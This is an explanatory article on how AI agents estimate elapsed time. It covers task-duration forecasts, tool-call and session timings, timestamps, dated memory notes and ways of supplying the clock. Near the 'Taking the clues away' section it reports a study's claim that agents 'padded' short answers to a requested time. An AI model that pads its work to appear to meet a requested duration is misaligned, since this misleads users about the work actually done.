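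Fable's forecasts for a human were about four times as long as its forecasts for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. If the models simply repeated human figures, all three wordings should have produced similar answers. Small changes of wording had much less effect. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the forecasts by 11% or less, and replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed them by about 3%.

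On short tasks, the models forecast that they would be no faster than a human, but on long tasks they forecast that they would be about ten times as fast. The gap was largest for reimplementing LuaJIT, a fast system for running Lua programs. Fable forecast 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a human, while Sol's forecasts were 4 hours and about 4,200 hours. The main exception was OSWorld, which involves operating a desktop computer and where both models forecast that human experts would do better than AI agents.

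These results rule out the simplest version of the human-scale explanation for long tasks, but not for short ones, where the models estimated about the same time for humans and themselves. A model can write in seconds what takes a person minutes, so these similar estimates may be why the forecasts in the same early study were most exaggerated for short tasks.

The models' explanations suggest another source for the forecasts. When estimating human time, the models occasionally named the person who had first done the work, but when estimating their own time, they listed the steps required and never mentioned being AI agents. They might have added up a typical time for each step, or started from a human figure and reduced it for large jobs. Either method could produce these forecasts, and explanations are weak evidence of how a model reached a number. Both models also expected to be slightly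 faster than "a frontier AI agent", although each of them is one. If a model had based its forecasts on knowledge of how fast AI agents work, its estimates for itself and for "a frontier AI agent" should have been nearly the same.

### Tokens and minutes point in opposite directions

The evidence suggests that agents don't calculate their forecasts from tokens and speed. If they did, an agent that underestimated its token use should also underestimate its time. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict how many tokens they would need to fix problems in real software projects. All the models underestimated, and the correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39 at best. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that five leading agents were too optimistic about their budgets and kept spending on tasks they were unlikely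 to complete.

Suppose an agent expects to write 10,000 tokens in 10 minutes but writes 20,000 in 5 minutes (invented numbers). Its two forecasts imply a speed of 17 tokens a second, a quarter of its real speed of 67. An agent could hold both beliefs if it greatly underestimated its speed, but it seems more likely that it forecasts time and tokens separately. The comparison between the studies isn't exact, because they used different tasks and mostly different models. Bai and colleagues also found that most of the tokens were input, which the agent rereads at every step, and reading a token takes much less time than writing one.

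Human working time would be an unreliable basis for an agent to estimate its own, even if the agent knew exactly how much faster it was than a person. In the study by Bai and colleagues, experts estimated how long each problem would take a professional developer. Agents tended to use more tokens on problems with longer estimates, but the relationship was weak. About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

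The amount of text also varies when the task stays the same. Bai and colleagues ran each agent four times on every problem, and the run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest. The amount also depends on the harness. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that Fable 5.1 generated about 80 tokens a second in both Claude Code and Codex, but typically wrote 1.6 times as many tokens in Codex when answering the same exam questions with the same requested times. To estimate how long a task will take, an agent that knew its speed exactly would still have to predict how much it would write.

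## Counting turns, tool calls and sessions

An agent can count other things in a transcript besides tokens. It may see that it has made 200 tool calls or that the user has sent 15 messages, or it may read in a saved note that this is session 12. It can estimate elapsed time from such a count if the time per item is known and fairly steady. This works for hourly log entries, but the time per tool call, message or session usually varies too much or isn't known.

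The general estimate is

elapsed time ≈ Σ *n*ₖ*m*ₖ + *W*

where *n*ₖ is the number of steps of kind *k*, *m*ₖ is the mean duration of such a step, and *W* is the time that no step covers, such as the hours before a user replies. Suppose an agent wrote 30 replies at 10 seconds each, ran 5 tests at 2 minutes each and waited 20 minutes for the user (invented numbers). The estimate is 5 + 10 + 20 = 35 minutes. The transcript shows both counts, but the three durations have to come from somewhere else.

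The sum also matches the elapsed time only if steps run one after another. Two 10-minute tests that run side by side add 20 minutes to the sum, though only 10 minutes pass.

### Two hundred tool calls

SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, publishes timings from people's everyday work with Claude Code and Codex. The roughly 338,000 Codex tool calls with complete timings took 598.6 hours in total, or an average of 6.4 seconds each from the model's request to the returned result. An agent that has made 200 tool calls in Codex could therefore estimate that they took about 21 minutes.

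The average depends heavily on which tools the agent used.

| Codex tool | Use | Timed calls | Total hours | Mean per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exec_command | Starts a command | 248,000 | 162.2 | 2.4 s |
| write_stdin | Waits for a running command or sends it input | 74,000 | 429.3 | 20.9 s |
| apply_patch | Edits files | 9,600 | 1.7 | 0.6 s |
| shell_command | Runs a command | 6,100 | 5.3 | 3.1 s |

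At these mean durations, 200 calls to exec_command take about 8 minutes and 200 calls to write_stdin take about 70. A run with 190 exec_command calls and 10 write_stdin calls should take about 11 minutes, while an even split should take about 39. Counting each tool's calls separately corrects for this difference.

Calls to the same tool can take very different amounts of time. In the SyFI TraceLab data, the median shell command across both agents took about 0.85 seconds, but one in a hundred took about 235 seconds or more. *TraceLab*, the paper by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues that introduced the data, concludes that the type of tool is not enough to predict how long a call will take, and suggests using what the command does and how long recent calls took. An agent could do the same, since it knows whether it asked for a list of files or a full test suite.

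A single long job can make the estimate far too low. If one of the 200 Codex calls is an hour-long test run, the tool time is about 81 minutes, but the estimate is still 21 minutes because the number of calls hasn't changed.

A count of tool calls also leaves out the time the model spends thinking and writing. For Codex, SyFI TraceLab reports 618 hours of generation and 438,814 tool calls, or about 5 seconds of generation per call. For 200 calls, that adds about 17 minutes and brings the estimate to 38 minutes. The true figure is probably higher, because some steps in the logs have no measurable generation time.

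Thinking time also varies a lot. In one run that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko describe, Fable 5.1 thought about a chemistry question for ten minutes before its first tool call, so a count of tool calls would have stayed at zero that whole time.

The length of some tool calls depends on how quickly a person responds. In Claude Code, AskUserQuestion asks the user a question, and ExitPlanMode asks the user to approve a plan. In the SyFI TraceLab data, AskUserQuestion calls took about 664 hours and ExitPlanMode calls about 239 hours, together nearly two-fifths of all tool time in Claude Code. ExitPlanMode averaged 21 minutes a call. A mean call time that includes these calls partly reflects how long users took to respond.

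### Random variation and a wrong mean

Some steps take longer than average and others take less, so part of the error cancels out over many steps. If the durations are independent, with mean *m* and standard deviation *σ*, the typical random error in the total, as a share of the total, is

relative random error ≈ (*σ*/*m*) ÷ √*n*

Random variation in step duration partly cancels out, so quadrupling the number of steps halves the relative error it causes in an estimate of elapsed time. Error from assuming the wrong average duration does not cancel. If an agent assumes 5 seconds for steps that average 10, its estimate will be about half the true duration whether it has taken 20 steps or 20,000.

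For tool calls, *σ* is large compared with *m*, because a few long calls take up most of the time. The table gives the distribution from SyFI TraceLab for Claude Code and Codex combined.

| Duration of the call | Share of calls | Share of tool time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 61.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 to 10 seconds | 25.4% | 4.2% |
| 10 seconds to 1 minute | 10.0% | 11.7% |
| Over 1 minute | 3.4% | 83.6% |

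(The site also lists percentiles next to its Codex totals, including a median of 0.16 seconds. Those describe only the overhead, meaning the part of each call outside the command's own running time.)

Long calls matter somewhat less in Codex alone. In an earlier and smaller release of the data, Zhu and colleagues found that calls of over a minute made up 3.1% of Codex calls and 61% of their total time, while calls of under ten seconds made up 88% of calls and 12% of the time. These shares imply that *σ* is at least 3.4 times *m*, so the random error for 200 calls is at least 24%, or about 5 minutes in an estimate of 21 minutes.

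The next table compares this with the error from a wrong mean. The agent would get such a mean if it learned from the running times that Codex reports for its commands. Those times leave out the overhead, so they average 5.0 seconds instead of 6.4.

| Tool calls | Expected tool time | Random error, at least | Error from leaving out overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
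| 200 | 21 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 2,000 | 3.5 hours | 16 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 20,000 | 35 hours | 52 minutes | 7.6 hours |

In short runs, random variation causes more error than using the wrong mean. A run of 20 Codex calls has about a 53% chance of containing no call longer than a minute, and runs without one take about 50 seconds on average instead of two minutes. The two sources cause equal error at about 200 calls, and at 20,000 calls the wrong mean causes nearly nine times as much error as random variation.

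The square-root rule is also too optimistic for most real work, because calls within a session tend to take similar amounts of time. An agent that runs one slow test suite 30 times makes 30 slow calls, with no quick ones to balance them. If the durations of any two calls in a session have a correlation of *ρ*, the random error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). With a correlation of only 0.05 (an invented figure), the error for 200 Codex calls rises from 24% to about 80%, and no number of calls would bring it below 77%.

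An agent could reduce both errors by timing a few of its own steps and using those times instead of a general average. It would need a clock for those measurements, but could then estimate elapsed time by counting steps.

### Event counts and agents' own reports

In a preliminary study of 200 runs in each harness, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko counted the visible events in each transcript, such as messages and tool calls, and measured how closely this count followed the true runtime. They also measured how closely the agents' own estimates, given after the runs had finished, followed the true runtime.

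| Correlation with true runtime | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Visible event count | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Agent's report after the run | 0.86 | 0.48 |

In both harnesses, the event count tracked runtime slightly more closely than the agents' reports did. The agents could have ranked runs by length about as well by counting events alone.

The figures for Codex may be much lower partly because its runs varied less in length. In the earlier ProgramBench experiment, GPT-5.5's runs in Codex lasted 5 to 38 minutes, while Opus 4.8's runs in Claude Code lasted 10 to 177 minutes. Correlations tend to be lower over a narrow range because chance differences make up more of the variation. Another possible cause is the write_stdin tool, since a single call can be a quick keystroke or a long wait.

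The correlations don't show how many minutes off an estimate will be. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko computed them on the logarithms of the durations, so multiplying every estimate by the same number leaves the correlations unchanged. Suppose three runs contain 50, 150 and 450 events and last 10, 30 and 90 minutes. An agent that assumes one minute per event will estimate 50, 150 and 450 minutes. Its estimates have a correlation of 1 with the true durations, but the last estimate is six hours too long.

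Even with the right number of minutes per event, some error remains. On a logarithmic scale, a correlation of *r* leaves √(1 − *r*²) of the original spread, which is 41% for the event count in Claude Code and 85% in Codex. If runs typically differ from the middle of the range by a factor of 2, knowing the event count would reduce the typical error to a factor of about 1.3 in Claude Code but only about 1.8 in Codex.

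It is unclear whether the agents' reports contain any information that the count lacks. An earlier analysis from the same research project found that they did. The reports still had a correlation of 0.4 with the true runtime after controlling for transcript length, so among runs with equally long transcripts, those that agents reported as longer tended to be longer. The later paper states that its correlations do not settle the question.

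The caution is reasonable, because the answer depends on how closely the reports follow the count. With the Claude Code figures in the table, the standard formula for partial correlation gives the remaining correlation of 0.4 if reports and counts correlate at 0.85, and zero if they correlate at about 0.95. Even a remaining correlation wouldn't show that agents sense time, because the transcripts in these studies contained timestamps the agents could read.

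### Messages and sessions

Messages and sessions are worse units than tool calls for estimating elapsed time, because most of the time passes between one message or session and the next. The table gives the durations SyFI TraceLab reports for both agents combined, where a request runs from the user's message to the agent's final reply.

| Unit | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
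|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stretch of model generation | 6.5 s | 13.7 s | 25.9 s | 1.5 min |
| Tool call | 0.3 s | 18.5 s | 13.5 s | 3.0 min |
| Request | 26 s | 3.7 min | 5.5 min | 37 min |
| Wait for the user's next message | 1.4 min | 39.5 min | 15.2 min | 11.2 h |
| Session | 4.3 min | 7.5 h | 4.6 h | 175 h |

More than nine in ten tool calls, waits and sessions are shorter than the mean for their type. An agent that multiplies a count by the mean will therefore usually overestimate, sometimes by a lot. Using the median will usually give a closer estimate for a single item, but the total will be far too low whenever the count includes a long one. Stretches of generation are the most regular unit, with a mean only about twice the median. Counting them should give a steadier estimate than counting tool calls, though generation accounts for only 38% of the time within a request.

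A conversation with 20 user messages has 19 gaps between them. The gaps total about 27 minutes if each is the median wait, or 12.5 hours if each is the mean. An undated transcript doesn't show which total is closer to the actual time. According to SyFI TraceLab, only about one wait in 25 lasted more than an hour, but those waits made up about 90% of all waiting time. The longest wait before someone resumed a session was about 31 days.

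These waits are the *W* in the formula, and in everyday use *W* is by far the largest term. In the data, waiting for people took up 91.6% of all session time, tools took 5.1%, and generation took 3.2%. An agent that knew exactly how long its own steps had taken could still account for only about 8% of the time.

A count of sessions leaves out even more time, because it doesn't include the gaps between sessions. In the TraceLab data, 52 users contributed 8,058 sessions over ten months. If all of them took part throughout, each started a session about every two days on average, and reaching session 12 would suggest that about three weeks had passed since the first. But someone who opens a new session for every small job could reach session 12 in one morning, while someone else might take a year. The average across users is a poor guide to either person's habits, and more data from other people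 would not fix that.

A model can use the number of messages to estimate the minimum time that has passed. A user needs time to read a long reply and type a detailed answer, so 20 such exchanges must have taken more than ten seconds, though they could have been spread over an afternoon or a month.

### Pauses between an agent's steps

Agents can also create gaps themselves. In AI Village, a project in which several AI agents share a group chat and work towards open-ended goals, an agent can choose to wait or pause. The project's public log of about 233,000 events records each pause as an action, so a one-minute pause and a one-hour pause each add one to a simple count of events.

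The earlier analysis that found the remaining correlation of 0.4 also covered 6,070 pauses in which these agents chose to stay idle. When timestamps were present, the agents tracked their working time very accurately. Over the pauses, however, the geometric mean gap between their estimates and the real time more than doubled. Counting should work worst during pauses, since an idle agent produces almost nothing to count.

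Asking several agents doesn't necessarily help, because they copy each other. After an agent had seen another agent's estimate, its next guess came within 2 minutes of that number, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. In one incident, an agent reported "80+ minutes" of work when 74 had passed. A second agent confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third then adopted it. Averaging these three reports would not reduce the error, because they amount to a single guess. This error was small, but a much larger one could spread the same way.

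### When counting works

Counting events works when they follow a regular schedule, the agent knows the interval between them, and none are missing from the record. If a program writes a log entry every hour and the log contains 25 entries, 24 hours passed between the first and the last. Up to another hour may have passed since then.

The day numbers in AI Village, a project run by AI Digest, are a real example. According to AI Digest's timeline, day 1 was 2 April 2025, and the numbers follow the calendar, including days without a new goal. An agent that knows this and sees "day 195" can add 194 days to get the exact date without relying on an average. The result is 13 October 2025, which matches the timeline.

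The same timeline shows how a known rate can go out of date. The agents ran for two hours a day at first, three from 18 July 2025 and four from 22 October. The timeline lists 15 hours of running time for days 195 to 199, which is five days at three hours. It lists 46 hours for days 202 to 213, which fits two days at three hours and ten at four. An agent that still assumed three hours a day would have calculated 36 hours for that second period, about a fifth too few.

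To convert days into working hours, an agent would need to know whether the schedule includes weekends as well as how many hours it runs each day. AI Digest's *How the AI Village works* gives the schedule as 20 hours a week, which is five days of four hours each. On a five-day week, days 202 to 213 would contain only ten working days and 38 hours, instead of the 46 hours on the timeline.

Tool calls can meet these conditions when the agent sets their duration. Suppose an agent checks on a long job by running a command that waits 30 seconds, and does so 40 times in a row. Then 20 minutes have passed, plus some overhead for each call. This is a much better estimate than multiplying 40 by the average duration of a tool call, which would give about 4 minutes in Codex.

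Missing entries make a count too low. A laptop that sleeps over the weekend may write no hourly entries then, so 120 entries could cover seven days instead of five. Agents have a similar problem when the harness compacts a long transcript into a summary. Zhu and colleagues found compaction in 9.7% of sessions, an average of 3.7 times in each. It occurred in 18.4% of Codex sessions and 4.5% of Claude Code sessions.

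After compaction, an agent that counts the tool calls it can still see may miss most of the ones it made. Compaction happens mainly in long sessions, where random variation in the time per call has also had the most chance to average out. A harness can avoid the problem by keeping a running total outside the transcript and adding it to each summary, but it could just as easily add the time.

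## Reading elapsed time from timestamps and stored records

An agent's transcript usually contains clock readings, so the agent doesn't need to count steps to estimate elapsed time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko searched the logs of Claude Code and Codex runs for information about time and found some in every run they examined. Many of the agents had also searched their own transcripts for this information.

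| Clue | Example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| File date | A listing gives 25 June, 21:41, as the time of a file's last change | One moment in the session, if the agent changed the file during it |
| Build or version-control log | An entry with the date and time of a saved change to the code | One moment, though the log may also hold entries from years earlier |
| Reported run time | A test program prints "Finished in 2.34s" | The length of one step |
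| The agent's earlier reasoning | "this should take about ten minutes" | Only a forecast |

### The time between two files

Suppose an agent lists the files in its folder early in a job, and the newest one dates from 21:41. In a later listing, the newest dates from 22:29. If the agent wrote both files during the job, 48 minutes passed between them. (The listing leaves out seconds, so the true gap could be up to a minute longer or shorter.)

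The whole job took longer than that because the agent also worked before writing the first file and after writing the last. The times below are invented.

| Event | Time | Does the transcript show the time? |
|---|---|---|
| The user gives the agent the task | 21:30 | No |
| The agent writes its first file | 21:41 | Yes |
| The agent writes its last file | 22:29 | Yes |
| The agent sends its final reply | 22:36 | No |

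The job lasted 66 minutes, so the file dates miss 18 of them. For any set of correct readings from within the session,

elapsed time ≥ latest reading − earliest reading

Further readings can raise this minimum but never lower it. For example, a build log line stamped 21:33 would raise it to 56 minutes.

The rule fails if the first file is older than the job. If the user had saved it at 19:41, before giving the agent the task, the difference would be 2 hours 48 minutes, which is far too long. The agent should use only files that the transcript shows it wrote.

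An agent that can run commands can usually get the current time from the computer, but a single reading at the end of a job doesn't show when the job began. The agent can estimate that from the dates of the files it created. If the time is 22:36 and the first file is dated 21:41, the job has taken at least 55 minutes.

The agent has to add up reported run times instead. The total leaves out the time the agent spent thinking, as does a count of tool calls.

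### Taking the clues away

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested how much agents depend on these clues by asking Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra how many minutes their finished runs had taken. The runs covered 23 AgentTime tasks: ten from CORE-Bench that involve reproducing published research results, ten hard science questions from GPQA Diamond, and three terminal tasks from TUA-Bench. The agents had not been given a time limit or asked to work for a set time.

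Each agent answered twice per task in each of five conditions, giving 46 answers per agent in each condition. In the first three conditions, the agent continued a copy of the finished session. In the other two, the researchers rebuilt the transcript from the log and sent it to the model without the harness.

| Condition | What the agent had to go on | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The finished session | The usual ones, plus one that reports elapsed time |
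| Native | The finished session | The usual ones |
| Context-only | The finished session | None |
| Replay | The rebuilt transcript | None |
| Scrubbed | The rebuilt transcript without timestamps and other explicit time cues | None |

With the elapsed-time tool, the estimates were almost exact. The typical deviation changed little across the next three conditions, then rose sharply in the last. The second-column figures for Fable and Astra are approximations derived from the published ratios.

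| Agent | Typical deviation with time cues | Scrubbed, all 23 tasks | Scrubbed, without the science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | about 1.4 | about 2.6 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.07 | 5.38 | 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 1.0 | about 2.6 | 1.4 |

For a 30-minute run, a deviation of 1.07 means an estimate of about 28 or 32 minutes, while a deviation of 5.38 means an estimate of less than 6 minutes or more than 160.

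Estimates of working time stayed accurate when the agents lost their tools, so the agents didn't need to look up file dates again. The estimates also stayed accurate when the model received only a rebuilt transcript, so the information came from the text rather than the live session. An agent that reports its working time to within a few per cent has probably read it from timestamps.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret because the last condition also removed the models' encrypted reasoning, which a model can read back but a user can't. This matters most for the science questions, whose transcripts contain little besides the question, the reasoning and the answer. Without the reasoning, the agent had almost no way to tell whether it had thought for 20 seconds or ten minutes. The approximate error on the ten science questions alone was a factor of 24 for Sol, 6 for Astra and 4 for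 Fable, which can be calculated from the published figures because typical deviation averages logarithms. Removing the time cues but keeping the reasoning would show how much each contributed.

The paper also describes these questions inconsistently. Its introduction attributes most of the increase to short questions that agents had "padded to the requested time", but its account of the experiment describes runs with no requested time. If agents had padded their answers by waiting, the wait would not have been visible in a transcript without time cues, which would explain some of the largest errors.

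The results for the other 13 tasks are more informative, because the tool calls and their output remained in the transcript. Without time cues, Astra would typically estimate a 20-minute run at about 14 or 28 minutes, and Fable at about 10 or 40. The agents could still judge the time by the amount of work in the transcript, or guess it from the type of task. Comparing their estimates with a fixed guess for each task type would help distinguish these two methods.

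Astra gave no number in 29 of its 46 scrubbed answers until the researchers asked again for a best estimate, and Fable did the same 8 times. Sol always gave a number at once, and its estimates were the furthest off. Giving no number was arguably more accurate, since the evidence Astra needed was gone, but the score counts only the number it gave afterwards.

### Notes for a later session

A transcript's timestamps help only while the agent can still read them. Many agents keep shorter notes for later sessions. In AI Village, an agent takes up to about 40 actions, then adds to its memory and starts a new session, according to AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026). If the memory exceeds its limit, the agent has to shorten it, which is another chance to lose a date.

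Suppose a note reads "The user took the dog to the vet yesterday." An agent that reads it three months later can't tell when the visit took place unless the note also includes the date of the conversation. A note that gives the full date of the visit, such as "The user took the dog to the vet on 14 March 2026," remains usable however often an agent copies it.

Memory systems differ in whether they convert such phrases into dates. The prompt in *ENGRAM* (2025) tells a model to work out each event's date from the message's date. In its example, a message from 22 July 2024 about visiting a park "yesterday" gets the event date 21 July. *TiMem* (2026) forbids its summariser to convert phrases such as "last night" into dates. This avoids conversion errors, which are dangerous because a wrong date looks more reliable than a vague phrase. But readers then need the summary's own date to work out when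 an event happened.

*DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, requires notes to keep a relative time word and add the date whenever the conversation's date makes it clear, as in "yesterday (2026-06-08)". A reader can then check the conversion against the original word. Phrases such as "a while back" can stay as they are, and the writer must never invent a date.

Some time phrases have no single correct conversion to a date. Ge, Romeo and colleagues (2025) point out in *TReMu* that "last Monday", spoken on a Tuesday, could mean the day before or the Monday of the previous week. The answering prompt in *From Memory Hits to Answerable Evidence* (2026) therefore tells the model to keep expressions like "the week before 9 July 2023" instead of choosing a day.

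The same prompt warns against treating a record's date as the date of the event. An example in *HERO* (2026), another memory system, may make this mistake. It pairs the date 15 March 2023 with the words "I went to the vet yesterday" and gives 15 March as the correct date of the visit. That is right only if the system had already replaced the date of the conversation with the date of the visit. Otherwise, the visit was on 14 March, and the same mistake would cause a much larger error if the speaker had said "last year".

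### Three dates for one fact

Suppose a user tells an agent on 12 June that builders started work on the kitchen on 1 June. On 30 June the agent asks and learns that the work is still going on. On 15 August the user asks for dinner ideas, and the agent has to decide whether the user can cook.

| Date to store | In the example | Age on 15 August | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the event happened | 1 June | 75 days | How long ago did the work start? |
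| When the agent recorded it | 12 June | 64 days | What could the agent have known on a given day? |
| When someone last checked it | 30 June | 46 days | How old is the latest evidence that it is still true? |

A system that stored only the recording date would date the start of the work 11 days too late. The error can be much larger when an agent takes in old documents. *Time and Space* (2026) notes that a record may describe something that happened long before the system stored it, and may arrive after the information has expired.

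Many facts are true only for a period, so a system also needs to record when they stopped being true. *LEDGER* (2026) calls this period the fact's *valid time*. For example, when a kitchen renovation ends, the system should add an end date to the old entry instead of deleting it, so that the agent can still answer "Could I use my kitchen in July?" *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends four timestamps per entry: the start and end of the fact's valid time, when the system recorded it, and when a newer entry replaced it. With these, someone reviewing a bad decision can tell whether a fact had changed or had been wrong all along.

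None of those four timestamps records when a fact was last checked. *ElephantBroker* (2026) comes closer, since it stores when a fact was last changed and last used, as well as when the event happened and when it was recorded. However, its searches favour recently used facts, and using a fact doesn't confirm that it is still true. If an agent relied on the kitchen entry to recommend takeaways every evening, the entry would still count as recently used after the builders had gone.

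An agent can sometimes learn that a stored memory is out of date without checking. Suppose it has recorded that a user's kitchen is unusable because of building work. If the user later mentions baking a cake at home, the kitchen probably works again. *STALE* (2026) tests whether agents notice when a later remark indirectly invalidates an older memory.

A memory note can keep the right dates but lose the wording that marks a fact as temporary. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*. They gave three models pairs of statements such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida" and had them write memory notes. In 210 of 381 pairs, the model changed "is working" to "works" but kept the other statement's tense. The reverse never happened. The memory system mem0 made the same change in 49 of 128 notes and usually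 kept the date.

The change can affect what an agent does months later. When Panthi and colleagues gave the notes to GLM-5.2, it acted without checking with the user on 64% of the "works" notes and 40% of the "is working" notes. Gemini 3 Flash showed a smaller difference in the same direction, another model showed the reverse, and others showed no difference, so the effect on models that read the notes is less certain than the loss of tense when models write them. Telling the model writing the notes to preserve tense eliminated the problem in two models but made it worse in two others, while storing the user's own words avoids it.

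### How much dated notes help

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LongMemEval*, tested whether dates help a system find the right memory. Their benchmark has 500 questions about long histories of dated chats. For the questions about time, they labelled each stored item with the dates of the events in it. They then had a model turn phrases in the question, such as "last weekend", into a date range so that the search could skip items outside it.

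When GPT-4o read the questions, recall (the share of the needed items that the search found) rose by an average of 11.3% when each item was a single exchange and 6.8% when each was a whole session. The 11.3% averages the relative gains in four settings. Most of it comes from one setting, where recall rose from 0.550 to 0.722. In another, recall fell from 0.499 to 0.495.

When a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, chose the date ranges, recall fell in seven of the eight settings because the model often invented a range or missed the time phrase. A wrong range excludes the item the question is about. Users also get dates wrong. *SodaMem* (2026) gives the example of someone who places a three-month-old fact "two months ago". It therefore ranks items within the range higher but doesn't exclude the others.

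After finding the right notes, a model still has to work out a date or duration from them. Ge and colleagues tested this with 600 multiple-choice questions about conversations that ran over several months. The table shows the percentage of questions GPT-4o answered correctly. The model reasoned step by step in every row except the last, where it wrote a short program to do the date arithmetic.

| What GPT-4o worked from | Date of one event | Which event came first | Time between two events | All questions |
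|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 67.8 | 74.5 | 49.2 | 61.7 |
| Ordinary summaries | 51.1 | 49.0 | 26.5 | 41.7 |
| Summaries with a date for each event | 83.3 | 78.4 | 58.6 | 71.5 |
| Dated summaries and a program | 84.5 | 81.4 | 68.4 | 77.7 |

Ordinary summaries gave much worse results than the whole conversation, while dated summaries gave better ones. GPT-4o often recognised that the ordinary summaries lacked the information needed to answer. The published precision and recall imply that it called about 367 of the 600 questions unanswerable, although only 112 were. With dated summaries, it called about 134 unanswerable.

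The program helped most with questions about the time between two events, which require subtraction, and hardly at all with questions about the date of a single event. The gains also depended on the model. For the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, dated summaries raised the overall score only from 28.5% to 30.7%. The test may favour dated summaries somewhat, because GPT-4o wrote the questions from lists of events with inferred dates, which closely resemble those summaries, although the researchers checked every question by hand.

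Both studies used models that are now old. The first study's official successor, *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), doesn't update the results about time. It tests what agents have learned about using particular websites and has no category for reasoning about dates.

The memory system *SAGE* (2026) made 22 errors on the original benchmark's questions about time. In 12 cases, the material the model used lacked evidence about dates. In 7 it got a duration wrong, and in 3 it confused the order of events or a similar detail. One question was how many days passed between buying running shoes on 10 January and some shoelaces breaking on 24 January. The search had found both dates, but the model answered 25 days instead of 14.

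Records of future events cause a different problem, because their meaning changes once the date passes. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who books a medical check-up for 6 May and returns to the conversation on 5 June. The record of the booking is still correct, but the appointment is over, and the notes don't show whether the user attended. In the paper's tests of similar cases, many answers still told the user to prepare. The error disappeared when the researchers supplied the comparison between the two dates. Memory software could do the same by adding "30 days ago" to a note whenever an agent retrieves it. The software would have to recalculate the label each time, since a stored "30 days ago" would go out of date just as "yesterday" does.

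### When the record is wrong

All of these methods assume that the stored dates are right. For the ProgramBench tasks, though, AgentTime's software incorrectly dated every submitted file 1 January 1970, the day from which many computer systems count time. Many agents had packaged their programs with a Python tool that rejects files dated before 1980, so 14 of 47 submissions failed to build and scored zero.

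Ofengenden and Andriushchenko regraded the work with every file dated 1 January 2000, which was also false but which the tool accepted. The error arose at grading, so it didn't affect the agents' time estimates. An agent that found files with the original false date in its folder would calculate a gap of zero between any two of them, or of more than 56 years between one of them and a file correctly dated to late 2026.

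Plausible errors are more likely than impossible dates and harder to spot. One can arise when an agent compares a log in London time with a file date in Paris time. Paris is an hour ahead, so a 20-minute job could appear to take 80 minutes if the start time is from London, or to end 40 minutes before it began if the start time is from Paris. The agent can avoid this by taking both times from the same clock or by checking the time zones first.

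An agent's guess about elapsed time can also end up stored as a record. In the AI Village incident described earlier, one agent reported "80+ minutes" of work, and two others repeated the figure. Each message in the group chat has a correct timestamp, but the timestamp shows only when the agent sent the message. If the agents then copy the figure into their memories, a later session will find three notes that agree and no sign that they all came from one guess. An agent's own forecast can also mislead it if a summary shortens "this should take about ten minutes" to "ten minutes".

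A written warning may not prevent this. According to a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AI Digest's page, Claude Opus 4.7 sent duplicate messages despite having saved a rule against them in its memory. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". GPT-5.5 then wrote a script to block duplicate messages, and DeepSeek-V3.2 designed a safeguard against confusing dates after its own mistakes three days earlier.

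Software could apply a similar safeguard to durations by requiring the clock readings used to calculate them. An entry such as "Worked 74 minutes, from 14:02 to 15:16" lets a later reader check the subtraction and compare the times with the log. An agent without readings can still store an estimate if the note labels it as one and names the agent that made it.

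## How agents behave when they are given the time

Most clock readings in an agent's transcript are there by accident, because build logs and file listings include dates. An operator can also supply the time on purpose, but the agent may not act on it, or may act on it badly.

### Four ways to supply the time

| Method | What the model receives | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the system prompt | The date when the conversation began | A few tokens | It doesn't advance |
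| Timestamp on each message | The time of every message | A few tokens per message | The model has to notice the gaps and work out their length |
| Clock tool | The time at the moment of each call | An extra step per call | The model has to decide to call it |
| Signal outside the text | Elapsed time since a chosen event | Access to the model's internals, and further training | Nothing in the transcript shows what the model received |

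A date in the system prompt is enough for an agent to choose the year in a web search, but it can't show that a user has come back after a week. In the small models described earlier, stating the year often didn't change which verb tense the model chose.

Timestamps on messages show the time that passed between them. At perhaps 15 tokens each, they would add about 3,000 tokens to a conversation of 200 messages. But the model gets no new timestamp while it writes a long reply.

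An agent can check the time with a clock tool, but the check itself takes time. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran GPT-6 Astra in Claude Code through an outside provider, its steps took a median of 25 seconds each, so one check could use up a third of a 75-second job.

### How a timestamp can defeat caching

An agent resends its whole transcript at every step. To avoid reprocessing the same text, providers use *prompt caching*, which stores the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuses them when the next request begins the same way. According to OpenAI, the entire stored section has to match. If the system prompt opens with the time to the second, that line differs in every request, and the provider has to reprocess everything after it.

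The difference in price can be large. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, each with the same 50,000 tokens after the line that gives the time. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Opus 4.7's prices per million input tokens as $5 without caching, $6.25 for tokens stored in the cache and $0.50 for tokens reused from it.

| Opening line | Calculation | Cost of the 50,000 tokens over 100 requests |
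|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 1 × $0.3125 + 99 × $0.025 | $2.79 |
| Changes every time, caching on | 100 × $0.3125 | $31.25 |
| Changes every time, caching off | 100 × $0.25 | $25.00 |

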